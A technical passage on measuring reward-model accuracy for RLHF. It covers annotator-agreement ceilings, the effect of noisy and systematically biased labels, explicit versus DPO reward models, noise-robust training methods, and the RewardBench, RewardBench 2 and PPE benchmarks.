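InstructGPT's reward models predicted their training annotators' preferences 72.4% of the time, almost exactly as often as those annotators agreed with one another. The models may have been at the ceiling or as much as 11 points below it. On HH-RLHF, Lin and colleagues' explicit models were well above the 63% agreement rate but below 75.5%. The range from 63% to 75.5% is only rough, because the 63% is agreement between researchers and annotators, and two annotators may agree more often.

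*TripScore* (2025), a paper on evaluating travel plans, applies the same reasoning to labels with three options. Its annotators agreed with each other 71.7% of the time, from which the paper calculates that a typical annotator matches the truth 83.9% of the time. A model that agreed with annotators 60.3% of the time would match the truth about 68.9% of the time. As a check, the calculation predicts that all three annotators agree on about 59% of items, which matches the observed rate.

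This check wouldn't work on ordinary preference pairs. When three people choose between two responses, they either all agree or split two to one, so the average agreement between two people already determines how often all three agree. Developers need at least four votes per pair to learn more about how disagreement varies across pairs.

Combining several experts' votes raises the measured accuracy that a perfect model could reach. Lv and colleagues took the majority vote of at least three experts on each pair. If each expert independently erred 20% of the time, two experts would agree on 68% of pairs, but a perfect model would match the majority of three on about 90%.

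A single annotator's score is therefore a poor ceiling on model accuracy when the labels come from a panel. Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *TASTE*, asked panels of five professional designers to rank AI-generated graphic designs. A small network trained on these rankings reached 61.1% pairwise accuracy, which they compare with a "single-rater ceiling" of 74.1%. A model could exceed 74.1% by predicting the panel's shared taste without any one designer's quirks.

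### Errors that a reward model can learn

The noisy-label formula also assumes that label errors are unrelated to how the model ranks a pair. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence on this in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*. They trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF and averaged their margins for the labelled choice in each validation pair. They then sorted the pairs by average margin, divided them into groups of 500 and had GPT-4 label them again.

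GPT-4 agreed with 95.6% of the original labels in the group with the largest margins in favour of the label, but with only 16.4% in the group with the largest margins against it. Random flips could explain both results, since a large margin against a label suggests that the label is wrong. Random flips would be no more common in the group with margins near zero than elsewhere, yet GPT-4 agreed with just 54.4% of the labels there. The annotators, GPT-4 or both must have been close to guessing on these pairs.

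If label errors are concentrated on pairs that the model finds hard, the formula can be badly wrong. Suppose that half the pairs are easy, with perfect labels that the model always matches. The other half are hard, with labels no better than coin tosses, and the model ranks 60% of these pairs correctly. Overall, its true accuracy is 80% and the flip rate is 25%, as in the earlier example. But its measured accuracy is 100% on the easy half and 50% on the hard half, for an average of 75%. Putting 75% into the formula gives a true accuracy of 100%.

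Systematic errors are worse, because a reward model can learn to predict them. Suppose that 25% of the labels are wrong, all because the annotators chose the longer response when the shorter one was better. A model that always prefers the better response would have a measured accuracy of 75%. A model that had learned to predict the annotators' choices exactly would score 100%, although its true accuracy is 75%. Measured accuracy is therefore no longer capped at 75%, and a developer who picks the model with the higher held-out accuracy picks the worse one.

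Testing on new annotators doesn't correct for a bias they share with the training annotators, so the 69.6% accuracy in OpenAI's test may partly reflect habits common to all its annotators.

Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, report a gain that is hard to interpret for this reason. They trained ten language models as reward models on HH-RLHF and then gave them four extra inputs: the response's length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal, and how closely it matched the prompt. ROC-AUC, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1, rose from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84. Each feature had a weak effect individually, so length alone doesn't explain the gain. But with ordinary labels, we can't tell how much of it comes from recognising better responses and how much from predicting the annotators' habits.

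### Explicit and implicit reward models

Two reward models with equal held-out accuracy can also differ on other data. Lin and colleagues found this when they compared explicit reward models with the implicit ones produced by direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The score of a response depends on how much more likely it has become during training:

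$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the trained model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before training and $\beta$ is a constant.

Lin and colleagues report that explicit and implicit reward models fit the training data about equally well. On held-out pairs from the same dataset, the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the experiments, essentially a tie. The researchers then tested the models in five settings where the test data differed from the training data. In three, they trained on one dataset and tested on five others. In the other two, they changed only the prompts or only the models that wrote the responses. Across the five settings, the implicit models were less accurate than the explicit ones, by 3% on average and by up to 7%.

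Changing the dataset affected accuracy more than changing the kind of reward model. In the three settings with different datasets, the explicit models averaged 76.6% on held-out pairs and 66.3% on the other datasets, while the implicit models averaged 76.7% and 63.5%. Part of this drop may come from noisier labels or harder pairs in the other datasets. To separate these causes from the effect of training, we can compare different models on the same test set. The table gives the accuracies of explicit reward models built on Gemma-2B, a Google language model with about 2 billion parameters.

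| Training data | Tested on UltraFeedback | Tested on HH-RLHF | Tested on Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 77.7% | 58.0% | 74.4% |
| HH-RLHF | 63.9% | 70.4% | 67.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | 66.2% | 54.2% | 74.1% |

On HH-RLHF, the model trained on that dataset scored more than 12 points higher than the others. On Chatbot Arena, the model trained on UltraFeedback did as well as the one trained on Arena, although GPT-4 had chosen the preferred responses in UltraFeedback and people had chosen them in Arena. UltraFeedback is also about 15 times as large as Arena. High held-out accuracy can therefore reflect broadly useful knowledge or preferences peculiar to one dataset.

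Razin and colleagues attribute the weakness of implicit reward models to their reliance on particular tokens (words and word fragments). An explicit model computes its score from an internal representation of the whole response, and responses with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. An implicit model learns by making the exact tokens of the chosen response more likely. Because token probabilities must sum to one, this can make a paraphrase that uses different tokens less likely.

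The researchers tested this by training explicit and implicit reward models to prefer responses that agreed with a statement over responses that disagreed. Both ranked the original responses perfectly. When they paraphrased the responses, the explicit models still ranked them perfectly, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time, ranking nearly all the pairs backwards.

In a more realistic experiment, Razin and colleagues trained models on UltraFeedback. When they paraphrased or translated the test responses, the explicit models had 66.5% accuracy and the implicit ones 60.2%. But on maths and code, the implicit models were more accurate, at 72.0% compared with 62.1%. Token-level cues explain why implicit models do worse when the wording changes, but not why they did better on maths and code.

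The accuracy gap between explicit and implicit models on ordinary held-out pairs differs between the two studies. On UltraFeedback, Razin and colleagues measured 75.2% accuracy for explicit models and 64.6% for implicit ones, while Lin and colleagues found a gap of at most about 3.5 points. The studies used different starting models, and Lin and colleagues tuned the learning rate and number of epochs separately for each kind of model, which may explain some of the difference.

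Razin and colleagues also tested a rival explanation, that implicit models do worse because they have to learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. They trained both kinds of model to recognise routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit models ranked 99.3% of unseen pairs correctly, slightly more than the explicit ones, but produced no correct routes.

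### Sampling error

Differences of two or three points, such as many of those above, can also arise by chance. For $n$ independent pairs and a measured accuracy of $m$, the 95% interval is approximately

$$m \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{n}}.$$

At 70% accuracy on 1,000 pairs, the 95% confidence interval extends 2.8 points either way, from 67.2% to 72.8%. Halving its width takes four times as many pairs.

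Correcting for label noise widens the interval again. In the earlier example, with a measured accuracy of 65% and a flip rate of 25%, the interval on 1,000 pairs is 3.0 points either way. The formula divides by $1-2f$, which is 0.5 here, so the interval around the true accuracy of 80% is 5.9 points either way, even if the flip rate is known exactly.

Several comparisons from one prompt provide less information than the same number of independent pairs. Suppose 1,000 comparisons come in groups of six, and the model's successes on two comparisons from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of the measured accuracy is then $1 + 5 \times 0.3 = 2.5$ times as large as it would be for independent pairs, and the 95% confidence interval at 70% accuracy widens from ±2.8 to ±4.5 percentage points.

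Comparing two reward models on the same pairs is more precise than their separate intervals suggest, because pairs that both models get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose one model scores 72% and the other 70% on the same 1,000 independent pairs, and they disagree on 100 of them, with the first model right on 60 and the second on 40. The 95% interval for the two-point difference is about ±2.0 points, so the first model's lead is borderline significant. If each model had been tested on its own 1,000 pairs, the interval would be ±4.0 points.

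## Accuracy on clean labels after training on corrupted ones

To measure how much wrong training labels reduce a reward model's accuracy, researchers corrupt a known share of the labels, train a model on the result, and test it on pairs whose labels they left unchanged. Repeating this at several corruption rates shows how accuracy falls as the labels get worse. Ordinary held-out labels can't show this effect, because developers rarely know which labels are wrong.

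Most of these experiments start from an existing dataset rather than a simulation with a known reward, so their test labels are only as accurate as the original annotations.

### Flipping labels and replacing them

A corruption rate of 50% can mean that a researcher flipped half of the binary labels at random or replaced half of them with coin tosses. Flipping half leaves no information in the labels about which response is better. Replacing half makes only a quarter of all labels wrong, because half of the new labels match the old ones by chance. Replacing every label with a coin toss has the same effect as flipping half.

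*Beyond Binary Preferences* reports an experiment that replaced labels with random grades on a seven-grade scale from −3 to +3, where 0 is a tie. Three grades favour each response, so a random grade reverses a preference with probability 3/7 and turns it into a tie with probability 1/7. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model from Meta, for five epochs on HelpSteer2, which has about 8,700 training pairs. Their model learns thresholds that divide the possible margins into seven intervals, one per grade. The loss, which they used instead of the Bradley-Terry loss, is low when a pair's margin falls in the interval for its label. They tested the models on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, another set of preference pairs.

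| Labels replaced | Preferences reversed | Preferences turned into ties | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 11% | 4% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 21% | 7% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 32% | 11% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 43% | 14% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

The reversal and tie columns follow from the probabilities above. When three quarters of the labels are replaced, 57% of all labels still match the original preference and 32% reverse it, which is why the model can still get 72.2% on RewardBench. When every label is random, the two shares are equal and accuracy drops to around chance.

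The researchers also tested milder noise by randomly moving labels up or down one grade. RewardBench accuracy stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, and the model trained with every label shifted scored highest. It probably did well because the labels still contained nearly all the information about which response was better. A one-grade shift can turn a slight preference into a tie, or the reverse, but it can't make a label favour the other response. Upward and downward shifts were also equally likely, so they mostly cancelled out, unlike a bias that annotators share. The paper instead calls the shifts systematic and credits the learned thresholds with absorbing them.

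The results with shifted labels also show roughly how much these scores vary by chance. Accuracy was 3.8 points higher with all labels shifted than with three quarters shifted, and more noise is unlikely to have caused the improvement. The paper describes the model with 25% of its labels replaced as matching the one without added noise, although it scored 3.9 points lower on RewardBench. That gap could be due to chance, especially as RM-Bench accuracy didn't fall. The 8.6-point fall with half the labels replaced is less likely to be due to chance.

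A model's score on one part of a benchmark can be further from chance than its average. The model trained on entirely random labels got 66.8% on RewardBench's reasoning pairs and 39.8% on RM-Bench's safety pairs. The model with half its labels replaced got only 61.9% on the same reasoning pairs. A model can't learn to recognise good reasoning from random labels, but it can end up with an arbitrary preference for some feature of the text. It then scores above 50% on subsets where most of the correct responses have that feature, and below 50% where most of the wrong ones do.

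These models didn't memorise their labels, even after five epochs of training. The more labels the researchers replaced, the worse the models fitted their training data, and with all labels random the fit barely improved during training. Networks can memorise random labels under other settings, so the learning rate, the loss or the length of training must have prevented it here, but the experiment doesn't show which.

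### Why random flips weaken a preference without reversing it

Suppose that annotators prefer response A with probability $p$, and that a researcher then flips a random share $f$ of the labels. The probability that a label favours A becomes

$$p' = (1-f)\,p + f\,(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p' - \tfrac12 = (1-2f)\big(p - \tfrac12\big).$$

If the flip rate $f$ is below 50%, $p'$ is on the same side of 50% as $p$, so the majority still favours the same response, but by less. For a pair with $p = 90\%$, the margin that minimises the Bradley-Terry loss falls from 2.20 with clean labels to 1.52 with 10% of the labels flipped, 0.66 with 30% flipped, and zero with 50% flipped. With unlimited data, a reward model would therefore rank every pair correctly at any flip rate below 50%, though its margins would shrink steadily as the rate rose.

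With limited data, accuracy falls before the flip rate reaches 50%. Flipping a fraction $f$ of the labels multiplies their average preference by $1-2f$ but hardly changes their random variation, and the noise in the average shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels. A model therefore needs about $1/(1-2f)^2$ times as many labels to learn a preference equally well, which is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20%, 6.3 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%. Accuracy should fall slowly at first and then quickly as the flip rate approaches 50%.

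Wu found this pattern on HH-RLHF, which has 160,800 training pairs. Wu trained the smaller of the two reward models, DeBERTa-v3-base, for one epoch at each swap rate, using five random seeds. Compared with training on unswapped labels, accuracy fell by 0.9 points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 with 20%, 4.5 with 30% and 17.4 with 50%. The last drop brought accuracy down to chance, or 50%, so accuracy without swaps must have been about 67%.

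The margin fell faster, as the calculation predicts. For a pair with $p = 90\%$, the best margin halves at a flip rate of 19%, and for preferences closer to even it halves at just under 25%. DeBERTa's margin halved at 16%, close to the prediction. The larger model's margin halved at 33%, a higher rate than the calculation gives for any single pair, so its margins presumably weren't at their best values after one epoch.

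Wu also counted confident predictions on the test pairs. With no training labels swapped, 39% of DeBERTa's predictions were both confident and correct. With half the labels swapped, almost none were. Confident wrong predictions did not become more common, so the random swaps had lowered the model's confidence without reversing its preferences.

Accuracy can fall only slightly even when many rankings change. With 10% of the labels swapped, the model ranked 11.3% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. Since accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, about 6.1% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Two models trained on the original labels with different seeds would also disagree on some pairs, so swapping didn't necessarily cause all of these changes. With 30% of the labels swapped, 20.4% of the rankings changed.

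### Unswapped labels are not clean labels

Wu tested every model on the same 8,552 pairs from the HH-RLHF test set. Nobody swapped these labels, but they came from the same annotation process as the training labels and contain the same kinds of error. Wu takes the 63% agreement between researchers and annotators to imply that 10–15% of the labels were wrong from the start. If errors are independent and equally likely on every pair, the agreement formula from the previous section gives an error rate of about 25%.

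If a quarter of the labels are already wrong, the swap rates understate the total noise. Swapping 10% of the labels raises the share of wrong labels from 25% to 30%, and swapping 30% raises it to 40%. These increases are smaller than the swap rates because some swaps correct wrong labels.

Errors in the test labels also make the damage look smaller. By the formula for noisy test labels, if a quarter of the test labels are wrong at random, measured accuracy falls by only half as much as true accuracy. The 4.5-point fall with 30% of training labels swapped would then be a nine-point fall in true accuracy. The test-label errors are probably part of the reason Wu concludes that accuracy is insensitive to corruption.

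Wu also found that the reward models relied more on length as the labels got worse. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.22 with 10% swapped and 0.29 with 30%. With half the labels swapped, it fell to 0.15, but the rank correlation was 0.39, because the scores had bunched together near zero but still tended to rise with length. Wu contrasts the 0.39 with the original 0.16, but these are different kinds of correlation, so the gap between them doesn't measure an increase. Swapped labels add no information in favour of length, so the models more likely came to rely on it because the language model already represents length strongly and random flips weaken the subtler preferences first.

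A paired test could detect the difference between a model trained on the original labels and one trained on corrupted labels, but developers seldom have an uncorrupted model to compare with. In Wu's experiments, such a test detected the 10% corruption in 64% of comparisons and the 20% corruption in all of them.

### How the fall depends on the data

Similar flip rates can have very different effects on different datasets. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, replacing half the labels in HelpSteer2 reversed 21% of the preferences and lowered RewardBench accuracy by 8.6 points. In Wu's experiment on HH-RLHF, swapping 20% of the preferences lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. HH-RLHF has about 18 times as many training pairs as HelpSteer2, so errors average out better, and its noisy test labels make the measured drop smaller.

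Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, flipped labels in several datasets, trained 3-billion-parameter reward models on them, and scored the models on RewardBench. Flipping 20% of the labels in Skywork lowered accuracy from 83.9% to 69.4%. The same flip rate in HH-RLHF lowered it only from 66.5% to 65.8%, but HH-RLHF isn't necessarily more robust, since the models trained on it had less accuracy to lose.

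The average for HH-RLHF also hides large changes in opposite directions. When the researchers flipped 40% of the dataset's labels, overall RewardBench accuracy fell by only 2.1 points. But accuracy fell by 9 points on chat and 11 on safety, and rose by 9 on reasoning, from 63.6% to 72.5%. Wrong labels are unlikely to have improved the model's judgment of reasoning. HH-RLHF consists of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, and a preference learned from them may have been misleading on the reasoning pairs. If so, flipping labels would raise the score by weakening that preference.

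### Errors concentrated on some pairs

The 50% limit applies separately to each kind of pair. Suppose the shorter response is better in a quarter of pairs, and annotators wrongly choose the longer one in 60% of these but label all other pairs correctly. Only 15% of all labels are wrong, but most labels on the pairs where the shorter response is better favour the longer one. If a reward model can tell these pairs apart from the rest, it learns the wrong preference for them, and its clean-label accuracy approaches 75% as training data grows. If 15% of labels were flipped at random instead, more data would bring its accuracy closer to 100%.

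Wu's targeted swaps are an artificial version of this. When Wu swapped the pairs with the smallest margins, DeBERTa ranked 40% of test pairs differently from the original model. The figure was 23% when Wu swapped the pairs with the largest margins and 20% after random swaps at the same rate.

Swapped labels did more damage on small-margin pairs, which is surprising because a swapped label on a clear pair produces a large gradient against a strongly established preference. Wu suggests that reward models learn disproportionately from close calls, but the experiment doesn't test this. Until someone repeats it on other data, the safer conclusion is that the same number of errors can do very different amounts of damage depending on which pairs are mislabeled.

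### Changing the loss

Several training methods aim to limit the damage from wrong labels, and they affect training accuracy and clean-label accuracy differently. The simplest methods change the loss. Zhang and colleagues adapted three such losses, published in 2023 or 2024 for direct preference optimisation, to reward models.

Label smoothing treats each label as correct with probability $1-\varepsilon$ instead of 1, like Cohere's soft labels but with the same probability for every pair. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a model minimises the loss by memorising every label, right or wrong, with a margin of 1.39, which gives 100% training accuracy. Smoothing therefore limits the margins, but training still pushes the model to fit wrong labels.

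Loss correction adjusts for a known flip rate $\varepsilon$. If $m$ is the margin in the label's favour and $\ell(m) = -\ln\sigma(m)$ is the ordinary loss, the corrected loss is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

Averaged over random flips, the corrected loss equals the ordinary loss on the true labels, which makes it attractive in theory. On any one pair, however, it keeps falling without limit as $m$ grows. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, its gradient never drops below 0.33 in magnitude, even on a label the model already fits with a huge margin, whereas the gradient of the ordinary loss fades towards zero. The correction therefore pushes a large network even harder to memorise individual labels.

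The last of the three, ROPO, reduces the influence of pairs with a high loss, on the assumption that their labels are probably wrong. This can keep a model from memorising errors, but it can also stop it learning from correctly labelled pairs that it ranks the wrong way.

The table gives accuracies for these losses and for the researchers' own method, peer review between two models. The HH-RLHF figures use that dataset's ordinary test labels, and the Skywork figures use RewardBench.

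| Method | HH-RLHF: 0%, 20%, 40% flipped | Skywork: 0%, 20%, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 68.1, 66.5, 60.0 | 83.9, 69.4, 60.6 |
| Label smoothing | 68.6, 66.1, 59.5 | 81.5, 74.8, 61.7 |
| Loss correction | 69.2, 65.9, 56.4 | 81.3, 73.7, 57.9 |
| Down-weighting (ROPO) | 69.3, 67.5, 52.8 | 81.9, 74.1, 64.0 |
| Peer review | 72.4, 70.4, 61.1 | 86.2, 78.8, 69.4 |

With 20% of Skywork's labels flipped, all three losses raised accuracy by four or five points. On HH-RLHF, they made little difference with 20% flipped, and all three did worse than the ordinary loss with 40% flipped. Loss correction divides by $1-2\varepsilon$, so at a flip rate of 40% it amplifies random variation in the labels as well as the signal. Accuracy with down-weighting fell almost to chance on HH-RLHF, perhaps because the predictions of a model that has learned little from noisy labels are a poor guide to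 which labels are correct.

### Filtering, flipping and peer review

Another approach is to remove suspect pairs from training. In a method called peer review, two reward models train side by side. In each batch, each model picks the pairs on which it has the lowest loss, and the other model trains on those. The researchers also sort the pairs by margin at the start of each epoch, so that the easiest come first. They drop 20% of each batch when they have flipped 0% or 20% of the labels, and 30% when they have flipped 40%.

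Two models are supposed to help because a single model that selects its own training data tends to keep the pairs that agree with its mistakes. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training on HH-RLHF with 40% of the labels flipped. On RewardBench, ordinary training gave 64.4%, a single model filtering by its own loss gave 67.6%, and the full method gave 74.4%. Sorting the pairs without any filtering gave 71.5%, so about seven of the ten points gained don't require removing any wrong labels. Sorting alone also raised accuracy by seven points when the model was trained on the original labels, which suggests that training order matters for reasons other than the added noise.

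The share of pairs to drop is hard to choose. With 40% of the labels flipped, dropping 30% of each batch gave 74.4% accuracy, but dropping 40%, the same as the flip rate, gave only 69.8%.

The study doesn't give training accuracies, but the losses show how far the models had memorised wrong labels. After training with 40% of the labels flipped, the researchers looked at the 40% of pairs with the highest loss. Of these, 83% had flipped labels under peer review and 78% under ordinary training. Even under ordinary training, then, most pairs with flipped labels were still among those with the highest loss after two epochs. If the model had memorised the wrong labels, their losses would have been about as low as those of the right ones.

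By those figures, dropping the 40% of pairs with the highest loss under peer review would leave 60% of the data, with 11% of the remaining labels wrong. Flipping the labels of those pairs instead would keep all the data, with about 14% of labels wrong. The remaining errors are not random, because both procedures keep errors that already match the model's preferences, and flipping adds more by reversing some correct labels. The earlier formula for how many labels a model needs, which favors the flipped set when errors are random, therefore does not apply. Training accuracy on the revised labels will be high because the model's predictions helped determine them, so it is weak evidence of clean-label accuracy.

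Flipping labels makes sense only where most of them are probably wrong. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4 disagreed with most of the labels that reward models strongly contradicted, but with fewer than half of those on pairs with margins near zero. If GPT-4 was right, flipping the labels on the near-zero pairs would corrupt more labels than it corrected.

*Optimal Transport* proposes a filter called SelectiveRM, which compares each label with the model's scores for responses of similar meaning, instead of relying only on the model's loss, and leaves out the labels that fit worst. The researchers flipped training labels on single responses, left the test labels unmodified, and measured squared error instead of pairwise accuracy. On HelpSteer, an earlier dataset in the same series as HelpSteer2, the error fell from 0.083 with ordinary training to 0.063 with SelectiveRM. Leaving out suspect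 labels without comparing meanings already reduced it to 0.065. Co-teaching, a 2018 method in which two networks exchange low-loss examples, reached only 0.080. All these models were small networks on top of a fixed reward model, so they may not show how well either method works when the whole language model is trained. In contrast to Zhang and colleagues' result, the best share of labels to leave out was close to the flip rate.

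In *WARM* (2024), Ramé and colleagues proposed weight averaging for reward models, which does not require judging individual labels. They trained several models from the same starting point with different settings and averaged their weights into one model. Patterns that all the models learn survive the averaging, while the effects of labels that each model memorises in its own way tend to fade. When they swapped 25% of the training labels, the averaged model fitted the wrong labels less well than an ensemble, which averages the models' scores instead. Its lower training accuracy was again a sign of less memorisation, and it was more accurate than the ensemble on data unlike the training set.

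None of these methods deals well with an error that most annotators share. If annotators consistently favour long answers, the mistaken labels have low losses, agree with labels on similar responses and get similar predictions from every model in a pair or an average. Correct labels that favour a short answer stand out instead, so a filter may remove them first. *Optimal Transport* acknowledges that its assumption may fail when errors resemble systematic patterns in the correct labels. Random flips can't test for this, so a method can do well in all the experiments above and still make a shared bias worse.

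## Fixed benchmarks as reference sets

Held-out sets differ between developers, so you can't tell from accuracies of 72% on one set and 68% on another which reward model is better. To compare models, checkpoints or results from different months, researchers use public benchmarks whose prompts, responses and labels stay the same. A shared set also allows paired comparisons, which detect smaller differences than tests on separate sets. AIMS Lab's *RewardBench* page, part of a Stanford database, gives item-by-item results for 118 models, and its RewardBench 2 page gives them for 188, so anyone can make paired comparisons without rerunning the models.

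A benchmark's items are fixed, but a model's accuracy on them can depend on how people run it. The reward model in *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) draws random scores for each response and averages them. Its accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 56.5% with one score per response and 65.6% with 32. Reported accuracies for the same model can also differ between papers. On JudgeBench, a set of pairs from difficult tasks, *Diffusion Reward Models* reports 53.2% for the reward model ArmoRM, while *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports 59.7%.

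### The first RewardBench

*RewardBench* (2024) introduced the first widely used benchmark for reward models, with 2,985 pairs on chat, safety and reasoning. In many pairs, one response is worse for a verifiable reason, such as a bug or a wrong fact. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) report in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* that the benchmark's builders took many pairs from existing evaluations of language models and verified the labels by hand.

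*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) reports a check of these labels on 50 pairs, sampled from those that the study's ten best reward models most often got wrong. Three doctoral students labelled each pair, and their majority vote agreed with the benchmark on 98% of them. The sample is small, so the 95% interval extends down to about 89%. But wrong labels should be more common among these pairs than in the rest of the set, so the overall error rate is probably low.

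RewardBench's main problem is that it has become too easy. Several reward models score around 95%, and AIMS Lab marks the set as saturated. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) adds that RewardBench favours reward models trained on preferences generated by GPT-4.

### How RewardBench 2 gets its labels

Malik and colleagues started with about 3,000 prompts for RewardBench 2 and kept 1,865. About 70% are previously unreleased questions that people had asked a chatbot and agreed to share. The researchers compared the prompts with twenty common evaluations of language models and found no overlap. Outside the Ties domain, each prompt has one correct response and three wrong ones. The table's last column gives the scores of one strong reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2.

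| Domain | Prompts | What makes a response wrong | Source of the labels | Example score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Factual errors | Two model judges that had to agree | 76.7% |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | It breaks an exact instruction | Checking programs, then manual checks | 37.5% |
| Math | 183 | A wrong answer | Majority vote among responses, then manual checks | 67.2% |
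| Safety | 450 | It complies where it should refuse, or the reverse | A model judge with written criteria, then manual checks | 96.9% |
| Focus | 495 | It answers a slightly different question | The way the responses were produced | 91.7% |
| Ties | 102 | It is not among several valid answers | Manual checks | 81.8% |

For Factuality, some wrong responses contain natural errors, and others come from models instructed to make subtle mistakes. GPT-4o sorted the responses into accurate and inaccurate ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate response in each set of four, and the researchers dropped the roughly 30% of items on which the two judges disagreed. This filter does not catch errors that both judges make, and it may also have removed some of the hardest items.

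Programs can check whether a response follows a precise instruction, such as putting an emoji at the end of every sentence, but a response that does so may be worse in other ways. The researchers therefore took all four responses to a prompt from the same model. They also dropped instructions that badly hurt the writing, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet.

For Math, the researchers sampled several responses from each of a group of models and took the most common answer as correct. A small language model compared the other answers with it. Differences in rounding and units make such comparisons unreliable, so the researchers checked every item themselves.

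The researchers also checked every Safety item and left out topics on which people reasonably disagree about what a model should do. Most recent models already handled the remaining prompts correctly, so to get wrong responses they had to use weaker models or instruct models to misbehave. This may make the wrong responses easier to spot.

Focus depends most on how the researchers made the responses. A language model altered each prompt slightly, and the wrong responses answer the altered version. For example, one original prompt asks for the arguments for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and a wrong response describes the environmental effects instead. The researchers checked that this method worked, but they did not check every item it produced.

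### Scoring ties

The Ties domain has prompts with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow." A reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong answer without strongly preferring one correct colour to another. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) gives the formula:

$$\text{score} = 0.6 \times \text{accuracy} + 0.4 \times \text{margin}.$$

A prompt counts towards accuracy if the lowest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. It counts towards the margin part if the gap between those two is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct answers.

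Suppose a reward model gives red a score of 3.0, green 2.7 and blue 2.5, and gives the highest-scoring wrong answer 1.5. The lowest correct score is 1.0 above the wrong answer's, and the spread among the correct answers is 0.5, so the prompt gets full marks. If red gets 4.0 instead, the spread grows to 1.5 and the prompt gets only 0.6. Ordinary accuracy would be the same in both cases, but in reinforcement learning a model with the second set of scores would push the policy towards always answering "red".

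Random scoring also does worse on Ties than on the other domains. With three correct and three wrong answers, it ranks all the correct ones above all the wrong ones only 5% of the time. The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so random scoring gets somewhat less overall than the 25% it gets on each of the other five domains.

### Harder items and the lower chance level

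Models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench, partly because they now have to rank the correct response above three wrong ones instead of one. Wang, He and colleagues' model also scored lower with more candidates on RMB, another benchmark. It picked the best response in 80.0% of the helpfulness items with two candidates and 68.2% of those with three.

The example model in the table ranks 94.3% of RewardBench's pairs correctly but averages only 74.0% on the five four-way domains of RewardBench 2. If the wrong responses in RewardBench 2 were no harder to reject than RewardBench's, the model would still get 5.7% of comparisons wrong. With three comparisons per prompt, at most 17.1% of prompts would contain a mistake, so four-way accuracy would be at least 82.9%. The four-way format can therefore explain at most 11.4 points of the 20.3-point drop, and harder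 items must account for at least the other 8.9.

The lower chance level alone probably explains much less than 11.4 points. If the model always picks correctly on some questions and picks at random on the rest, a score of 94.3% on pairs means it always picks correctly on 88.6% of them and gets half of the rest right by chance. If it still got that 88.6% right with four options, it would score 91.5%, less than three points lower. Real mistakes aren't random, so this is only a rough estimate.

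Differences between the domains support the same conclusion. All five domains have the same format and chance level, yet the model scores 96.9% on Safety and 37.5% on precise instructions.

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B has the highest overall score in Malik and colleagues' RewardBench 2 table, at 84.1%. It scores 98.4% on Focus but 66.3% on precise instructions. AIMS Lab does not mark the benchmark as saturated, and no general successor seems to have replaced it. *RewardEval*, listed at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, has the same abstract as RewardBench 2 and appears to be the same benchmark under another name. Some newer benchmarks cover particular uses, such as *OSReward* (2026) for reward models that judge computer-use agents. Claude Opus 4.8 has the highest accuracy on OSReward, at 89.7%.

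### Crowd votes, programs and model judges

Three other benchmarks get their labels in different ways. Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), by Frick and colleagues, has two parts. The first contains 16,038 votes from 6,120 Chatbot Arena visitors on responses from 20 models, in more than 121 languages. Each label is one person's vote, and people disagree, so the highest achievable accuracy is below 100%. In Wang, He and colleagues' comparison, the best reward model correctly predicts 70.6% of these votes.

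To average out the noise in individual votes, Frick and colleagues also use each reward model to rank the 20 language models and compare the result with the ranking from human votes. The 20 models form 190 pairs, with about 84 votes per pair.

The second part of PPE has 2,555 prompts from five public tests of knowledge, maths, science, coding and instruction following. Each prompt has 32 responses from a single model, and programs mark each response as right or wrong. The researchers left out most prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses were correct. They measured accuracy on five pairs per prompt, each with one right and one wrong response. The model made these errors without being asked to. Because both responses in a pair come from the same model, a reward model can't find the error by recognising which model wrote it.

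Even with reliable labels, a model can score well through other shortcuts, such as judging by length. Frick and colleagues included a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which presumably prefers the longer response. It scored 31% on the coding pairs, so a rule that always preferred the shorter response would score about 69%. Only one of the 15 reward models and judges in their table did better than that.

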